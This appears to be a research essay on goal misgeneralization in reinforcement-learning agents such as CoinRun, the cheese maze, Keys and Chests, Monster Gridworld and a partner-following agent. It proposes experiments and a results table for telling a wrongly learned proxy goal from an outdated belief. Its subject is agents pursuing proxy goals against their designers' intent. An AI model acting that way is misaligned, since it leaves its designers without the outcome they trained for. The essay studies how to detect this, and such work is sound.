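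Armstrong and colleagues' method for CoinRun assumes the goal reading. It uses different rewards that fit the training levels, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end, and needs no new reward information from the altered levels. Its success doesn't show that the original agent had the wrong goal, since an agent steered towards coins may also learn to recognize them better. On the belief reading, the agent should instead consider different ways the game might work, as Ghosh and colleagues meant their set of four policies to do.

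Trinh and colleagues' agent asks for help when it is unsure which action to take. This requires no assumption about the cause of the failure, but the agent must be unsure at the right moment. A confident agent won't ask for help as it passes the coin, whether it wants to reach the end or expects the coin to be there. Their agent asked for help at the far wall, which was too late because it had already passed the coin. The helper program that took the screen as input did learn to react to the coin, but only after training on levels with displaced coins, which the original agent lacked.

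## Which experiments would settle each case?

Retraining can change an agent's goals and beliefs together, so a better experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes one thing at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a shift "proxy-distinguishing" if the same behaviour satisfies both the intended goal and the proxy goal on most training levels but not on most later ones. Moving the CoinRun coin is such a shift, but it doesn't separate a wrong goal from a mistaken belief. An agent that wants to reach the end runs past the moved coin, and so does one that wants the coin but fails to recognise it. A good test therefore needs more than a conflict between the two goals. It needs levels on which a wrong goal and a mistaken belief would lead to different behaviour.

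### Show the agent that the belief is false

The simplest test is to give the agent clear evidence against the belief and see whether it changes course within the same episode. An agent with an outdated belief should change course, while an agent with a wrong goal has no reason to.

An agent can also fail this test because it has no memory, or because it never needed that sort of evidence in training. The experimenter should therefore check that it responds to similar evidence about something else. If an agent keeps returning to an empty wall, and also keeps trying a door it has just found locked, we learn little about its goal from its behavior at the wall.

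Psychologists have run comparable tests on animals. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior* (1980), Hammond made thirsty rats equally likely to receive water whether or not they pressed a lever, and they pressed less. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a food, then made them ill after they ate it. The rats then pressed less, even though they received none of the food during the test.

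### Change what the proxy costs

A detour test puts two things that an agent might want in different directions and varies how far away they are. If the agent never takes a longer path to reach one of them, it probably doesn't want that one.

Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid that heads for square $x$ and may or may not also value square $y$. By moving the walls, an observer finds that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ is 4 steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, then

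$$\gamma^{4}R(y) > \gamma^{11}R(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(y) > \gamma^{7}R(x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, the figure Amin and Singh use in their simulations, $y$ must be worth at least 21% as much as $x$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, as in the games of Langosco and colleagues, it must be worth at least 99.3% as much. Those agents have so little reason to avoid a detour that it would have to be about 2,300 steps long to reveal a tenfold difference in value. Brown and Young's maze agents suit the test better, because they lost 0.1 points per step and earned 1 point for the goal object, so ten extra steps used up the whole reward.

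A detour shows that something matters to the agent, but not why, as with the maze agent that went further out of its way for cheese near the corner. The test is more informative if the agent can see that the proxy won't lead to the intended goal. An agent that wants coins should not make a detour to reach an end wall with no coin beside it, while an agent that wants the wall should still make one.

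### Read or edit the network

If we could find the part of a network that encodes the agent's belief, we could correct that belief and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The agent should then do what its designers intended if the problem was an outdated belief, and keep pursuing the proxy if the problem was a wrong goal.

A false belief would be easiest to tell from a wrong goal in an agent like the one imagined in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which plans with separate parts for predicting the results of its actions and predicting the reward. A false belief about location would be in the first part, but a false belief about what earns reward would be in the second, where it would still be hard to tell from a goal. The CoinRun and maze agents don't plan this way, so an experimenter has to look for a signal inside the network and change it. The change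 might put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the signal might mix a belief with a tendency to act.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids the search by training a policy that people can read directly, a decision tree made of yes-or-no questions about what the agent sees. One test used DistShift, a small grid game where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The tree earned an average reward of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary neural network.

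The tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the agent's left, and don't step into lava. Those rules were enough for the agent to follow the wall to the goal in this grid, but it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. After they retrained the agent on random layouts, the new tree identified the goal and moved the agent into it.

Neither reading describes the original tree well, because it had no belief about where the goal was and wasn't aiming for the corner. Ordinary networks also got stuck on the altered layouts, but they may have learned different rules. We can't safely find out by translating a trained network into a tree and reading the tree. When the researchers tried this, the reward fell by about 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations, depending on the size of the tree, so the tree was no longer the same policy.

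### See how far a correction spreads

An agent that learns that coins can move should use that knowledge everywhere and for every purpose. If coins later became harmful, for example, it should watch for them in the middle of the level as well as at the end. A few contrary examples should be enough to correct its belief. If reward has instead shaped a wrong goal, we would expect the agent's behavior to change more slowly, and the change to stay closer to the situations in which it lost reward.

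It is best to count the contrary examples within an episode, while the weights stay fixed. Even then, a network might treat two coins alike because they look alike on the screen, without having learned anything general about coins.

### How many environments does a test need?

Learning everything about an agent's goals takes quite a few experiments. Amin and Singh give a procedure for an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter first pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay put or switch to the other square in the pair, which halves the candidates for its favourite square. Repeating this finds the favourite, and a similar search finds the least favourite. The agent then chooses between each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds to find where it would switch. For 100 squares, each measured to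 within about 1%, the procedure takes about 20 environments.

Observing behaviour in one environment isn't enough to identify the reward. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, and the rewards were 0, 1 or 10. The best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that an observer needs at least two sufficiently different environments. It adds that predicting behaviour in a new environment doesn't require identifying the reward fully, and most of these tests need only prediction.

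But these results concern agents that act optimally in each environment, and an agent with an outdated belief may not. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) use an agent's behaviour to jointly infer its rewards and how its environment works. This helps an observer who doesn't know how the environment works. To test the belief reading, however, we would have to infer how the agent thinks the environment works, which may differ from how it actually works.

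Adding environments doesn't solve this problem by itself. In Rawat and Rust's example with ten states and two actions, a policy takes 10 numbers to describe, while beliefs about where each action leads take at least 180. If the agent could have unrelated beliefs in every environment, each new environment would add 10 numbers of evidence but at least 180 unknowns.

A practical test therefore has to compare a few specific explanations. Two environments could separate four explanations if each ruled out half of those remaining. The experimenter would still need to repeat the test on many levels and on several agents trained from different random starting points, because results from one network, even across a thousand levels, may not hold for others.

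### CoinRun with two coins

The original CoinRun agent can't learn from surprises, because it has no memory and the level ends when it gets the coin. An experimenter would have to train a new agent that has a memory and observes its latest reward. Each training episode would consist of several levels, with the coin always at the end wall and the memory carrying over between levels. The test levels would have one coin in the middle and another at the end.

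When a level has only one coin, an agent that is certain the coin is at the end has to choose between what it expects and what it sees, but adding a second coin lets it collect both. Fetching a coin five steps off the route delays reaching the end coin by ten steps, which reduces the value of the end coin by about 1%. So an agent that wants coins should make the detour if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the object is a coin.

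An agent that fails to recognise the middle coin will still run past it, so some levels should place the coin in a narrow passage where the agent can't avoid touching it. The agent then gets 10 points in an unexpected place. If it wants coins or reward, it should start looking for similar objects in later levels, but if it wants to reach the end, it should carry on as before. Some levels should also have nothing at the end, so that an agent that thinks the end earns reward can find out that it doesn't.

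The agent must also be able to learn from surprises in general. We could check this by adding two doors to the training levels, one of which gives a small reward, and changing which door is rewarded from episode to episode. If the agent never learns which door to use, we can't conclude much from its failure to learn about coins.

### The maze with a false cheese signal

Mini and colleagues have already run much of this test on the agent whose cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region. They removed the cheese, placed the cheese signal at each square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight there. Their score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

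If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. It could still arrive after a wrong turn, but the signal doesn't control the route by itself. Mini and colleagues also tuned the strength of the edits to get the largest effect, so the signals may have been stronger than any that real cheese produces.

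A useful next step would be to try this on the agent from the standard example, whose cheese was always in the corner square during training. If the agent has an outdated belief, its network should contain a signal for the cheese's location that stays on the corner wherever the cheese is, and changing that signal to the real location should send the agent there. If the agent has the wrong goal, its network should either contain an accurate signal that the agent ignores or have no such signal.

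Training a new agent could help show whether such a signal is a belief about where the cheese is or just an instruction to go somewhere. The agent would gain a point for reaching the cheese in most training mazes but lose a point for reaching it in mazes with a red border. If the signal is a belief, planting it should attract the agent in ordinary mazes and repel it in red-bordered ones. If planting the signal attracts the agent in both, the signal is closer to an instruction.

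### Keys at a price

The original Keys and Chests agent lost almost nothing by collecting surplus keys, so collecting them was weak evidence of what it wanted. In a better version, each key would deduct points, and each level would display the deduction and the number of chests left. An agent that expects to need every key should accept a deduction up to the expected value of opening another chest. If a chest earns 1 point and a key deducts 0.2, taking the key is worthwhile only if the agent has more than a 20% chance of using it.

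The experimenter would then find the most that the agent will give up for another key when it already has enough for the remaining chests. An agent whose goal is to open chests should give up nothing once it takes the display into account, whereas an agent that pursues keys for their own sake should give up about the same amount however many chests are left.

The agent has to learn what the price and the chest count mean before the test. Varying the prices in training doesn't spoil the test, because every key still opens a chest. The chest count is harder to teach, because an agent that always has too few keys can ignore it. One solution is to add training levels in which the agent starts with all the keys it needs and must leave by a door once it has opened every chest. It can then use the count to decide whether to keep searching.

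### Shields after a long quiet spell

In Monster Gridworld, the belief reading needs an agent that expects the monsters to return. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often they come back and treats every possible rate as equally likely. After $n$ steps without monsters, the chance that it should give to a return within the next 25 steps is

$$\frac{25}{n+26}$$

This falls from 49% after 25 quiet steps to 20% after 100 and 5% after 500. If the agent loses 3 points when a monster catches it without a shield, as assumed earlier, even the first shield is worth less than an apple after about 50 quiet steps. The agent should therefore collect fewer shields as the quiet continues, unless it wants shields for their own sake, in which case it should keep collecting them at the same rate.

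The agent needs a memory to track how long the monsters have been gone, practice using that memory over long episodes, and some reason to expect the monsters back. An experimenter could train it on episodes of several hundred steps in which the monsters always return, after pauses of different lengths, and then test it on episodes in which they don't. These changes give the belief reading a fairer chance, but they also make the game different from the original.

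### A partner who leaves, and two partners who disagree

The partner-following agent already has a memory and observes its reward, so the experimenter could test the original network. A bad partner would lead the agent around the wrong route and disappear after, say, 2 penalties in some episodes and 20 in others. Earlier calculations suggested that about five penalties should be enough to overturn the trust that training justified. If the agent can update its belief, it should repeat the wrong route less often after 20 penalties than after 2. If its goal is to imitate, the number of penalties should make little difference.

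The agent goes round the five spheres in a loop, so there are only 12 possible orders if an order and its reverse count as one. An agent that chose among these 12 at random would repeat the bad one about 8% of the time. The agent may not know how to find the right order on its own, so the experimenter should also count starting to avoid the spheres as a change of mind.

An agent that trusts its partner unconditionally would still behave like an imitator here. Offering it a reliable and an unreliable partner together would help, because it could follow the reliable one instead. This requires a new agent trained with two reliable partners, since the original might be confused by seeing two at once. An agent with no preference would have only about a 2% chance of following the reliable partner in at least 15 of 20 episodes. The partners should also swap roles partway through some episodes, in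 case the agent just prefers how one of them looks.

### What each result would mean

| Test | Wrong goal | Outdated belief | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoinRun:** one coin in the middle, one at the end | Ignores middle coins, even after one has earned it 10 points | Collects both coins, or starts to do so after touching a middle coin by accident | Keeps pressing right, whatever is there |
| **Maze:** move the cheese signal in the standard agent | The signal is accurate or missing, and editing it changes little | The signal stays in the corner, and correcting it sends the agent to the cheese | The agent follows the signal in some places but not others |
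| **Keys:** show the price and the number of chests left | Pays the same for a key however many chests are left | Pays less as the number of chests falls | Takes keys that lie on its path, whatever the price or number of chests |
| **Shields:** remove the monsters for good | Collects shields at a steady rate | Collects fewer as the quiet continues | Collects fewer shields and fewer apples |
| **Partner:** remove a bad partner after 2 or 20 penalties | Repeats the bad route equally often | Repeats it less often after 20 penalties | Wanders, even after following a good partner |
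| **Partner:** offer a good and a bad one together | Follows either | Switches to the good one | Follows neither |

The results may be less clear than this. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects and recorded how often the agent reached neither within 200 steps. These tests should also count such failures, so that we don't mistake an agent that has merely lost its skills for one with an unusual goal.

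### Would a new agent tell us about the old one?

Moving the cheese signal and removing the bad partner would both work on the original networks. The other tests, including the maze test with red borders, need new agents, and their results may not apply to the originals. An agent that has a memory, observes its reward and has practised learning from surprises is much more likely to form beliefs it can revise. Even if such an agent had an outdated belief about coins, the original agent might only have a habit of running right.

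We also can't treat a retrained agent as the old one with an extra skill. Brown and Young found that when two goals share a feature, reversing the order in which an agent is trained on them can significantly change what it ends up preferring.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by making one change at a time and checking after each that the agent still fails the standard test. If the failure disappeared after a change, we couldn't learn much from later versions about its cause in the original. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run, so four versions of the CoinRun agent, with ten random starting points each, would take about 1,200 hours, or somewhat more if memory slows training.
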